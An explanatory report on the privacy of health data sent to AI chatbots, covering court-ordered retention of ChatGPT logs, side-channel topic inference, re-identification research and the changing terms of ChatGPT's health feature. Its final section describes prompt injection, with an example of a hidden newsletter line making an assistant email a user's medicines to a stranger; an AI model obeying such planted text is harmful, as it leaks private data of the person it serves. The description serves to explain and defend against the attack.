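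OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad, rested on speculation about what the logs might show, broke promises to users and conflicted with privacy norms. It had also told the court that it could not preserve only the chats that mentioned the publishers' articles. The publishers replied that OpenAI had a duty to keep relevant evidence from the day they sued. According to the law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Wang was concerned that even short-lived data could affect whether the evidence was representative. People who delete their chats may well use ChatGPT differently from people who don't.

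Wang declined to reconsider, and OpenAI (2025) took its objection to District Judge Sidney Stein on 3 June. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reported that Stein rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings. His reasoning is legally strong, but few users would expect a copyright dispute between two companies to lead to their chats about depression being kept.

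On 9 October the court approved an agreement that ended the general duty, which had lasted about four and a half months, as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI said it would continue to store some data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access, but no longer had to keep chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep chats from accounts or web domains that the Times named, according to Particle.news' *Judge Ends Broad ChatGPT Log Retention, Keeps Targeted Exceptions in NYT Case*.

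### Twenty million chats for the publishers

In their lawsuit, the publishers wanted OpenAI not only to preserve chats but also to hand over 120 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample and offered to search it for conversations that involved the publishers' work.

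Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs after removing identifying details. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and rejected the argument that it would invade users' privacy, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. The sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Because it came from ChatGPT itself, it could include symptoms that people typed there, but not prompts that health apps sent through the API.

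The first version of the sample, from December 2025, shows how hard it is to make chats anonymous while keeping them useful. OpenAI used an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March, Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

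In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused the company of destroying virtually all of its API logs and billions of ChatGPT conversations, including chats that users had deleted. They also alleged that the deletions continued after the order of 13 May, and that OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the sample because it had deleted the originals. They argued that OpenAI could have searched its logs all along, since it already had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed.

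These are the publishers' accusations, and OpenAI disputes their account of its search tools. But if they are right about the API logs, OpenAI mostly did delete what it had promised to delete, which is good news for users of health apps. Someone who deleted a ChatGPT conversation in the summer of 2025 is worse off, because it isn't clear whether OpenAI still has a copy. OpenAI says publicly that it holds data from those months in secure storage, while the publishers say that it kept deleting data.

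*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, as of 2 November 2026, the court had not yet ruled on the main question in the case, whether training on the articles was legal. The preserved data is therefore still potential evidence more than a year after the order to collect it ended. An operator who wants to keep a deletion promise has to rely on the provider never storing the prompt, or on the prompt containing little worth preserving.

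### Routers, cloud companies and logging services

Prompts may pass through other companies before they reach the model provider. A model router, such as OpenRouter, gives developers a single API for models from many providers and forwards each prompt to whichever is cheapest, fastest or available. The router has to decrypt a prompt to forward it, so it can read everything in it. It can also send two of Anna's questions to providers with different storage terms. An operator who promises users 30-day deletion has to check the router's terms and those of every provider the router may choose.

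Large cloud companies also sell access to other companies' models. If an operator uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the data under its own terms, and Anthropic's retention policy mostly doesn't apply. Another company may be involved even when the operator connects directly to the model's developer. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare for requests to its US and European regional addresses, and Cloudflare's equipment decrypts the traffic inside the region.

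The outside logging services that operators use to find faults also hold copies of prompts and answers. Anthropic can export these records to a service the operator chooses, which then keeps them under its own retention rules. Similarly, if an agent on OpenAI's API sends part of Anna's profile to a remote tool server run by another company, that company decides how long to keep it. Zero data retention at the model provider doesn't affect any of these copies, so an operator that paid for it could still have a year of prompts stored in a debugging tool.

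### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Someone who can't decrypt a chat may still learn what it is about. Language models produce text in small pieces, and most apps display each piece as it arrives. Encryption hides the letters but not the approximate length of a piece or when it was sent. If an answer begins with the pieces "Yes", "," and " half", their lengths are 3, 1 and 5 characters. Encryption adds roughly the same number of bytes to each, so an observer on the same Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can see the pattern of lengths.

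In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the size and timing of encrypted packets reveal a chat's topic. They sent 28 language models 100 ways of asking whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the packets. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering chats from the packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly.

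That test is easy because real chats on any one topic are rare. The pair therefore also estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated chats for every one on the target topic. For many models, the classifier could still find 5% to 20% of the target chats without a false alarm. An observer watching a million chats, 100 of them on the topic, would find between 5 and 20 of those and flag none of the others.

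The experiment covered only one topic, money laundering, which isn't medical. An observer would also need to train a classifier for each model and topic. But questions about abortion or HIV are just as distinctive, and some governments and employers would like to know who asks them.

After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud service added random text of varying length to each streamed piece of an answer. Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced protection. The researchers found that random padding, sending several pieces together, and inserting dummy packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

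The providers' padding may not help a user whose app goes through the operator's server. The server removes the padding when it reads the answer, and if it forwards each piece to the phone as it arrives, the original pattern reappears on the user's Wi-Fi. The operator can add its own padding or send the whole answer at once. If it sends the whole answer at once, Anna would wait a few seconds longer, and an observer would see only how long the answer was and when it came.

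## Identifying a patient from many small disclosures

A model provider can identify a patient even if the app operator deletes her name from every prompt. Each prompt adds a few facts about her, and a provider that keeps her prompts can combine these facts until they describe only her.

*PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real emergency-department records to measure how far many small disclosures can identify a patient. In its set-up, a small language model runs on a hospital's own computers, handles one patient at a time and can send questions to a stronger model at an outside company. This arrangement, which researchers call delegation, gives the hospital better answers but also gives the company whatever the small model writes in its questions.

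### What the attacker has

The records come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of 425,087 emergency visits by 205,504 patients to one Boston hospital. It contains no names, so the team invented a name, occupation, employer, home address and next of kin for each test patient. This let them count how often the small model passed such details on.

For each visit, the small model had to predict the diagnosis code, whether the hospital would admit the patient and, if so, whether it would record a procedure. The model could consult three remote "specialists", copies of GPT-5.6-Luna with different instructions. Each specialist saw only the messages it received and could ask for one more fact before answering. The team told the diagnosis specialist to ask about the patient's work and employer. The admissions specialist asked where the patient lived, who was at home and who paid for the care. A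 doctor might well ask the same, since it is harder to send home someone who lives alone.

The threat model (the assumptions about who might misuse the data, and how) assumes that the small model can be trusted and that the remote models are "honest but curious", meaning they follow their instructions but may ask for more, keep everything they receive and pool it. To simulate an attacker, the team had another language model read all the messages from a visit and fill in a form with the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, means of arrival and number of earlier visits. Software then looked for matches among all 205,504 patients, as if the attacker had the hospital's complete register.

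### Why two harmless prompts can identify someone

The team measured anonymity with k, the number of people in the register who fit the disclosed details. For one visit,

k(Q) = |{p ∈ R : p ⊨ q(Q)}|

Q is the set of all messages that leave the hospital during the visit, and q(Q) is the set of quasi-identifiers the attacker finds in them. R is the register, p is a patient in it, ⊨ means "fits", and the vertical bars mean "count". A patient fits if at least one of their visits matches the quasi-identifiers. Vital signs only have to be close, and details missing from the messages don't rule anyone out. If the small model sends nothing, every patient in the register fits, so k is 205,504.

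For a patient with T visits,

k_linked = |{p ∈ R : p ⊨ q(Q₁)} ∩ … ∩ {p ∈ R : p ⊨ q(Q_T)}|

For each visit, the attacker lists the matching patients, then keeps only the people on every list. An extra list can remove people but never add any, so the number of people left (the linked k) is at most the smallest k for a single visit.

Suppose that a small clinic's register has eight patients.

| Patient | Age | Type 2 diabetes | Takes sertraline | Penicillin allergy |
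|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | 47 | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | 47 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dora | 47 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emma | 33 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fiona | 58 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Greta | 64 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helen | 71 | No | No | No |

On Monday, Anna asks about a snack bar, and her app's prompt includes her age and the fact that she has diabetes. Four people match these details (Anna, Beth, Carla and Dora), so k, the number of people who match, is 4. On Thursday, she asks about an antibiotic, and the prompt says that she takes sertraline and is allergic to penicillin. Anna, Emma, Fiona and Greta match, so k is again 4. Only Anna matches both prompts, so linking the two prompts reduces k to 1.

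The same thing happens in a register of 200,000 people. If each prompt's details fit one person in 500, each prompt alone leaves 400 candidates. If the two sets of details are unrelated, together they fit one person in 250,000, so on average they match less than one person besides Anna. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found a similar effect in movement data from 100,000 people in Japan. One known place and time singled out about 13% of them, and two singled out about 97%.

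The attacker also has to know that both prompts are about the same person. Wang's team assumed the attacker knows this. In a consumer app, the operator often links them by sending the same user code with each prompt.

### Results with 100 patients

The main test used 100 patients with three to ten visits each. The team called a patient re-identifiable if k was ten or less, because the US agency that runs Medicare doesn't publish counts of fewer than 11 people. They compared three systems, each with two local models.

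The plain delegation system relied on written instructions that prohibited sending names, addresses, occupations and employers, even if a specialist asked. The instructions also told the model to give an age range, describe vital signs in words, and remember that others could link its consultations across visits. PAPILLON, an earlier system, has the local model rewrite each outgoing message to remove private details. PrivMeSA, the team's own system, trains the local model to decide what to send.

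| System | Mean accuracy | Visits in which it sent a personal detail | k ≤ 10, each visit alone | k ≤ 10, visits linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local model Gemma 4 12B** | | | | |
| Instructions only | 0.564 | 94.3% | 48% | 92% |
| Rewriting (PAPILLON) | 0.526 | 21.2% | 1% | 8% |
| Trained (PrivMeSA) | 0.592 | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| **Local model Granite 4.2 8B** | | | | |
| Instructions only | 0.425 | 98.0% | 74% | 99% |
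| Rewriting (PAPILLON) | 0.420 | 79.9% | 42% | 91% |
| Trained (PrivMeSA) | 0.583 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-Luna reached an accuracy of 0.623 when it had the full record and did the job alone, so this is roughly the ceiling.

The instructions had very little effect. When specialists asked, Gemma gave them the patient's occupation in 69.3% of visits and the next of kin in 72.8%. The median k, the number of names on the attacker's final list, was 12 for a single visit and 1 for linked visits.

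With Gemma, the rewriting system withheld every address, employer and next of kin, and leaked only occupations. But it was less accurate than plain delegation, and because it checked each message separately, linking messages raised the share of re-identifiable patients from 1% to 8%. With the weaker Granite model, the system barely worked. This is a concern for operators who want to run a small model on phones, which can't run large ones.

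When Gemma was trained to do the whole job alone, it scored 0.562, almost exactly the same as the untrained Gemma that consulted the specialists and exposed 92% of the patients. The comparison isn't quite fair, since training took 1,700 other patients' records, and an untrained Gemma working alone scored only 0.485. Still, a hospital that had those records would have gained no accuracy by instructing an untrained Gemma to consult the specialists instead. The specialists did help the trained model, mostly with diagnosis, where it scored 0.380 with them and 0.305 without.

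### How the training worked

PrivMeSA trains the local model by having it attempt each case eight times, scoring the attempts with a program, and making the better ones more likely. An attempt earns points for correct predictions, for withholding the invented personal details, and for a high k over the whole visit. The program uses the logarithm of k, so going from 1 matching patient to 10 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

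Rewarding a model for privacy barely changed its accuracy. In a shorter training run, a model rewarded only for correct answers reached an accuracy of 0.499, and one also rewarded for privacy reached 0.502. The first model sent a personal detail in 40.1% of visits, and the second in 6.6%. So most of the personal details weren't helping the specialists answer.

But the 0% in the table depends on how the team trained the model. When they shortened the run and used a single remote consultant, linking still made 61% of patients re-identifiable. Another version trained with specialists that never asked for personal information, so it had no practice at refusing. When specialists later did ask, it sent a personal detail in 80.8% of visits, and linking made 81% of patients re-identifiable.

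Rewarding the model directly for a higher linked k made privacy worse, leaving 96% of patients re-identifiable. The untrained model's linked k was already 1 for most patients, and handling one visit carefully couldn't raise it while the patient's other visits remained identifying. Careful and careless attempts therefore got the same score, so the model had no difference in reward to learn from.

PrivMeSA also saves general lessons from its consultations, such as which code fits uncomplicated influenza, and checks them before sending a question. In a run over 897 visits, this reduced messages per visit from 7.02 to 5.98 without lowering accuracy.

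One test patient was an 81-year-old woman with shortness of breath. Under plain delegation, the messages matched only two patients in the register. The rewriting system hid her exact age, but when the specialist asked about an invasive procedure, it replied that there had been none. The local model could not confirm this, and the specialist relied on the answer. The trained system called her an older adult, declined to give her work history and answered the procedure question from its stored lessons. It got both the diagnosis and the procedure right, and its messages still matched 22,799 patients.

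### How far this applies to consumer apps

Some of these numbers need correcting before they are applied to Anna. A result of 0 in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The attacker was also told to ignore age ranges, so "older adult" ruled out nobody. A real attacker would exclude the young patients among the 22,799, which would probably still leave thousands. The form had no fields for medicines, laboratory values or dates, and a health app's prompts contain many of these. On the other hand, the team left out visits in which the attacker misread a detail. A real attacker wouldn't know which visits those were and would sometimes identify the wrong person.

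The most important assumption is the register, which lists all the patients in Anna's city. Wang and colleagues describe k as a measure of risk given this register, not as a model of any particular provider. A model provider has no such list, so it would have to compare Anna with the general population.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026) estimates how many people fit the details disclosed in ordinary chatbot questions. The researchers collected 166 real questions in which people disclosed something about themselves, some of them without a name, email address or similar identifier. Their software prompts a language model for the share of people each detail describes, then multiplies the shares by the size of the population. If the question gives no clue about the population, the software assumes 400 million English speakers. The researchers haven't checked the estimates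 against real statistics, and multiplying the shares tends to make the estimate too low when details go together, as having diabetes and taking metformin do.

The same method gives a rough idea of how anonymous Anna is. If her country has two million women aged 47, one in ten of them has type 2 diabetes, one in ten of those takes sertraline, and one in ten of those is allergic to penicillin, then about 2,000 women fit her description. If one in 90 of these women has a blood test on any given day, the date of one of Anna's tests leaves about 22 women, and the date of a second probably leaves only her.

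Only someone with laboratory records could use the dates this way. Anna's insurer has such records, and a criminal might steal them. The model provider can only narrow her down to one of 2,000 people, unless she types her employer's name or sends a photo of a letter from her doctor.

Another difference is that the specialists' questions were designed to draw out personal details. The team didn't test plain delegation to specialists that ask for nothing, so it's unknown how much of the 94.3% is due to the questions. Most consumer apps don't need such questions, because they put the profile into the prompt before the model replies.

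Emergency patients with three to ten visits also make few disclosures compared with Anna, who sends 90 prompts a month. If her app includes the whole profile every time, linking her prompts reveals little more, because the first one already contains nearly everything. Linking matters more if the app sends only the relevant facts. It might mention her diabetes on Monday and her sertraline on Thursday, and after a month the provider could have reassembled most of the profile. To know how anonymous Anna is, the operator therefore has to measure k over everything sent so far. To protect her anonymity, it also has to give her a new code often enough that the provider can't easily link her prompts.

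### Two ways to de-identify data under HIPAA

HIPAA's definition of de-identified data is a useful standard even for an operator the law doesn't bind. An attack from the 1990s influenced the rule, which dates from 2000. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, found the hospital records of the Massachusetts governor William Weld by matching ZIP code, date of birth and sex with public records. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* later calculated that the match had a 77% chance of being correct. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

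eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* contains the current text. It gives an organisation two ways to de-identify health data.

Under the method known as Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household. They include:

- names, telephone and fax numbers, and email addresses
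- places smaller than a state, although the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area
- all parts of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89
- social security, medical record, insurance, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device numbers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints, voiceprints and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

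The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the person from what remains.

To meet Safe Harbor, the app would have to remove Anna's name, her account number, and the day and month of her blood tests from the prompt. Her age, sex, diabetes, depression, medicines, allergy and test results can stay. A user code made by scrambling her email address must also be removed, because the rule allows only codes that aren't derived from information about the person, though a random number might be allowed.

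Safe Harbor would have done little against the attacker in the hospital experiment. It allows a hospital to keep an exact age under 90, sex, vital signs, the complaint and the means of arrival, which are the details the attacker matched. It also doesn't list occupation among the identifiers to remove, so in most cases Gemma could have disclosed that too.

The other method is expert determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge determines, and documents, that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert can take into account who will receive the data, so Anna's prompt without her name might meet the standard if it goes to a model provider but not if it goes to an insurer. But the recipients can change, and people who typed symptoms into ChatGPT in 2023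 probably didn't expect newspaper publishers to receive a sample of the chats.

Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information* quotes HHS, the US health department, as setting no explicit numerical level for a "very small" risk, and as warning that an expert's decision may need another look when technology changes. Ontario's privacy commissioner uses a chance of 0.09, or about one in eleven, according to *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026). That nearly matches the threshold of ten patients in the hospital experiment.

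HHS acknowledges that both HIPAA methods for de-identifying data leave some risk that patients could be identified. Even so, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts the data once it is de-identified, so a hospital may sell de-identified notes or send them to any model provider.

### Re-identifying notes

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested the Safe Harbor approach on 222,949 notes about 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed the identifiers with a standard tool, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict six facts from the remaining text: sex, borough, whether the patient's neighbourhood was rich or poor, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. BERT predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

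The team used the predictions to filter a list of about 17,000 patients, then picked one of the remaining people at random. At best, they picked the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. Guessing the most common answers instead of using the model succeeded at best 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made the attack about 37 times as successful.

On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.57 at predicting a patient's borough from the diagnosis alone, 78.35 from the de-identified note and 82.78 from the original note. Removing the identifiers therefore removed only a small part of the note's information about where the patient lives.

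Jiang and colleagues' estimate of more than 800,000 exposed people doesn't follow from multiplying 0.34% by the 278 million Americans who live in cities. The attack picks at random among everyone who fits, and many more people would fit in a list of the whole country. The attacker also needed thousands of labelled notes to train the best model, although 1,000 were enough to beat guessing. However, 0.34% is the average risk, and a patient with a rare disease faces a greater one. Real attackers could also search social media instead of picking at random.

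Newer models make that sort of search easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a few clues about people's film ratings and asked them to find those people in an anonymous Netflix dataset. The agents identified 79.2% of them, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent with internet access could use people's text to identify users of the forum Hacker News and people interviewed by an Anthropic chatbot. Neither study used health records. But Anna's prompts also contain text she wrote herself, and over a month this could easily include her job, her town and her daughter's school.

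Tools that remove names from such text can miss many of them. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which tools that look words up in a dictionary found 97% of the names, while a model trained on a different set of notes found only 39%. An operator should therefore test such a tool on its own users' messages, and should expect even a good one to miss about three names in a hundred.

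### Re-identifying test results and sensor data

The date of a laboratory result can help identify the patient. *Record linkage without patient identifiers* examined about two million test results from South Africa's HIV programme. The researchers wanted to join two databases that had no shared patient number, so unique results were useful to them. The type of test, the date and the clinic singled out 21.6% of the results in one database. Adding the patient's sex and age raised the share to 89.3%.

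Anna's prompt contains the type of test, her sex, her age and three full dates, so it lacks only the name of the clinic. Safe Harbor would remove the clinic and the exact dates, which are the right details to remove here. An app loses very little by following the rule, since "three months ago" is as useful to a dietitian as "18 June".

*Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* gives a good argument against reading too much into such percentages. Suppose an insurer sees a row in a published study describing a woman born in 1963 with a long-term blood-sugar value of 7.2. It doesn't know which customer she is, or whether any of its customers took part. If it breaks into the hospital's records to find out, the break-in is to blame, not the table. Similarly, a model provider that knows Anna's three blood-sugar results doesn't know her name.

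The argument is weaker for data stored for years, because the missing information can turn up later. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern that is unique to one person but can't be linked to a name until identifiers become available. One stolen laboratory database would be enough to link Anna's results to her name.

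Raw data from wearable devices is the extreme case. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) reports that the WristPrint study re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw wrist movement, and that other researchers have recognised people from fewer than ten steps. Safe Harbor lists fingerprints and voiceprints as examples of biometric identifiers but doesn't mention the way a person walks.

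Nebeker and colleagues propose that researchers combine the signal into totals, such as a step count, before sharing it. Health apps mostly do this already. A prompt that reports 6,200 steps and seven hours of sleep does not show how Anna walks.

Totals such as daily step counts can identify someone if there are enough of them. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* points out that successful re-identifications, whether from film ratings, web searches or genes, have relied on data with many details about each person. A year of daily step counts is 365 such details. If an app sends them all, the company that made the user's watch could find that user in its own records almost immediately, so the app should send only a weekly average or a trend such as "rising".

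## ChatGPT's health feature and its memory

When someone connects medical records to ChatGPT, the records go into an account that usually has an email address attached, so nobody has to re-identify them. OpenAI runs both the app and the language model, and the privacy of the records depends mostly on its own rules about when ChatGPT reads them, what the company uses them for and how long it keeps them. OpenAI changed those rules three times between January and November 2026.

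OpenAI first called the feature ChatGPT Health and now calls it Health in ChatGPT. It is available in the US on free and paid consumer plans, and HIPAA doesn't cover it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the announcement of the current version, reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, up from 230 million in January. Anyone can ask such questions without connecting health records.

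### Where the records come from

According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users can connect ChatGPT to Apple Health, the patient portals of many US hospitals and clinics, One Medical (a chain of clinics) and Function Health (a laboratory testing company). In November OpenAI added Health Connect, the Android counterpart of Apple Health (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*).

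Apple Health stores health data on the iPhone, and other apps and devices can add to it. The user chooses which categories ChatGPT may read, such as sleep or workouts. Oura rings, WHOOP bands, Garmin watches and the food diary MyFitnessPal can write to Apple Health, so ChatGPT can receive data from each through that one connection. Some values don't reach Apple Health, such as a sleep score that a company calculates by its own method.

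*Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) named b.well, a US company that gathers medical records at the patient's request, as OpenAI's partner for connecting hospital records. b.well says its network includes more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, along with laboratories and other sources. Suppose Anna lives in the US. She would search for her hospital in ChatGPT, sign in to the hospital's portal and agree to share her records. b.well would then fetch them through FHIR, a standard format for exchanging medical data, and ChatGPT would sync them.

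b.well also has an app of its own, described in CMS's *b.well Connected Health*, a page from the US agency that runs Medicare. That app verifies a patient's identity, then merges clinical and insurance data from every connected organisation into a single record without duplicates. A merged record is convenient for Anna, who no longer has to carry papers between doctors. It also saves an attacker the work of linking, since anyone who opens it sees both her diabetes and her depression.

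b.well kept a copy of the records, at least in the first version of the feature. The help page for that version, OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, promised that disconnecting would delete them from b.well. OpenAI's current help page and privacy notice don't mention b.well, so a user can't tell from them whether it still fetches the records, or when it deletes its copy.

After the first sync, ChatGPT shows the user a list of conditions and medicines to correct, because a hospital's list often includes drugs that the patient stopped taking long ago. Corrections stay in ChatGPT and don't change the hospital's record. ChatGPT also invites the user to add their family's medical history, which describes relatives who may never have heard of the feature.

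### When ChatGPT reads them

Once the records have synced, ChatGPT can use them in any conversation where it determines they are relevant. It can use them for health questions, such as comparing a new laboratory result with an old one, but OpenAI also gives the examples of finding a restaurant that suits someone's allergy and planning a gentle weekend for someone with an injury. Typing "@Health" makes ChatGPT more likely to use the records. ChatGPT can also act without being prompted, for example when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend in Apple Health data.

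OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how ChatGPT judges relevance, or whether a restaurant question brings in only the allergy or also the whole medicine list. This matters even if nobody outside OpenAI sees the prompt, because the feature works with ChatGPT's voice mode. If a spoken restaurant tip mentioned Anna's antidepressant, everyone at the table would hear it.

### How the terms changed in 2026

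| Date | Where ChatGPT could use records | Permission by default | Training on chats that used records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | In a separate health space | Automatic inside that space | No |
| 23 July | In any chat | ChatGPT asked before each use | No, whatever the user's setting |
| 14 September | In any chat | For new connections, no question except for sensitive actions | No |
| 19 November | In any chat | As in September | Possible, depending on the user's setting |

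In January OpenAI offered the health space to a small group of early users. ChatGPT could use a fact from an ordinary chat, such as a recent move, in a health chat, but it could not use health chats, files or memories in ordinary chats. OpenAI didn't train its models on anything in the space, including what people typed there without connecting any records.

In July OpenAI dropped the requirement to use a separate space. It had found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside that space, and it concluded that moving there was an unnecessary step. This is plausible, since people do ask about food allergies while looking for recipes. But the figure doesn't show that they wanted their hospital records available in those conversations. Some may have asked about a headache outside the health space because they didn't think the question needed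 their records.

The July version was stricter than January's in that ChatGPT needed the user's permission before each use, unless the user chose to always allow it. It was looser about training, because OpenAI promised not to train on chats that used connected records but applied the user's ordinary training setting to other health chats. If Anna typed a long message about her depression without connecting anything, the January space would have kept it out of training, while the July version would have done so only if she had turned training off. Early users' old chats remain in a separate project with the original separation.

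Under the September change described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), new connections follow the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", so ChatGPT can read the records whenever it finds them relevant and asks only before a sensitive action. The help page also lists a stricter level at which ChatGPT always asks, one that allows only reading, and one that allows everything, which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk.

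OpenAI again gave a figure of more than 70% as its reason, but this time the figure was the share of Health users who had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. The remaining users, fewer than three in ten, had presumably seen the question and chosen to keep being asked. A new user who wants to be asked now has to find the setting. The figure probably overstates how many users had thought about the choice, because the permission prompt offered "always" next to "once", and people who are tired of a prompt tend to press whatever makes it go away.

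The largest change to the privacy terms came in November. The help page still contained the July promise early that month, but OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows OpenAI to use conversations that refer to the synced data, and content derived from that data, to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI still doesn't train its models on the synced data itself. It says the purpose of the change is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant.

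Suppose Anna asks whether her blood sugar is improving, and ChatGPT answers that her fasting value fell from 148 mg/dL in March to 131 in September, and that this is good progress for someone with type 2 diabetes on metformin. OpenAI promises not to train on her laboratory record, but it may train on the chat, which contains the same values, her diagnosis and her medicine. The promise therefore mainly protects the parts of her record that never come up in conversation.

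Users can turn off model improvement under the notice, which suggests that it is on by default. Someone who connected a hospital in August because of the July promise would have to notice the new wording and change a setting to opt out. OpenAI says only that it "may" send an email or notification about material changes. The notice also doesn't specify when it starts to apply to chats, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI may train on chats that people had under the July promise.

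OpenAI's advertising policy is also less clear. In July, OpenAI ruled out using either the records or the chats about them to target ads. In its November notice, it rules this out only for the synced data. OpenAI may not have intended a change, but users can't rely on the older wording.

The harm that training would do is hard to estimate. In January OpenAI wrote that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats, and a model is unlikely to repeat one person's blood sugar reading. But more people and systems may handle the chat, because OpenAI may review content it uses for improvement. Anna can avoid this by turning off the setting, which also applies to her memories.

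### What disconnecting deletes

Once ChatGPT has quoted a record in a chat, the account contains that information in at least two places. OpenAI's controls delete them separately.

| What the user does | What goes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects a hospital or Apple Health | Data synced from that source, within 30 days | Chats that quote it, and memories from those chats |
| Deletes a chat | That chat | The synced records |
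| Deletes a memory | That memory | The chat it came from |
| Locks a chat with a PIN | Nothing | Everything, though the chat no longer shows in history or search |
| Turns Health off for a linked teenager, as a parent | The connection and the synced data | The teenager's existing chats |

Suppose that Anna changes hospitals in December and disconnects the old one. By January OpenAI will have deleted the laboratory results synced from it. Her October chat with the values 148 and 131 will remain, and so will a memory that she has diabetes, if ChatGPT saved one. To remove everything, she has to find and delete each chat that drew on the records, then check ChatGPT's saved memories. This is much harder after two years than after a week, particularly since ChatGPT can now use records in chats about recipes and holidays.

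Temporary chats create no memories and don't appear in the chat history. Since August, users can let these chats draw on existing memories and plugins, so Anna should be able to ask about her results in one without leaving a lasting copy in her history. If she saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and her memory and training settings apply to it.

A court can also stop OpenAI from deleting chats on schedule, as the preservation order of 2025 did.

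### Plugins and hostile text

Records can also leave ChatGPT without an attack, through the other services that a user connects to it. Under the January version, an app the user had enabled could receive relevant parts of the conversation and of the user's memories, along with the IP address, device type, language and approximate location. If Anna asked a grocery app for a week of low-sugar meals, the grocer would learn something about her diabetes from the request.

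A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in a web page or email as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It becomes dangerous for health data when the same assistant can read private records, reads text written by strangers, and can send information out.

For instance, Anna asks ChatGPT to read a newsletter and reply to the sender. Somebody has hidden a line in the newsletter telling the assistant to include the reader's medicines in the reply. If the attack works, the sender receives "metformin, sertraline" from Anna's email account, and the reply looks normal to her mail provider.

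OpenAI's main protection applies before ChatGPT does something in another plugin that could disclose health information. A check compares the sharing with what the user asked for, and ChatGPT asks the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI gives the example of emailing a training plan based on Apple Health data to a running partner. It also has testers attack the feature and uses the results to strengthen it. In Anna's case, the check should catch the disclosure of her medicine list, because the list has nothing to do with answering a newsletter. If she had asked ChatGPT to "deal with my inbox", it would be much harder to decide what matched her request.

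The September default removed an earlier warning. When ChatGPT still asked before every use of the records, Anna would have seen a request for her health data during an ordinary email task and could have refused. Under the new default, ChatGPT reads the records without asking, so her protection depends entirely on the check before sending. Users can restore the earlier warning by choosing "Always ask".

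An assistant can disclose a fact by sending an email, which is easy to recognise, but also through a search query or, as in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, through the option it clicks. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a web search that contains a diagnosis counts as a sensitive action. It also hasn't said how often its checks fail, so outsiders can judge their design but not how well they work.

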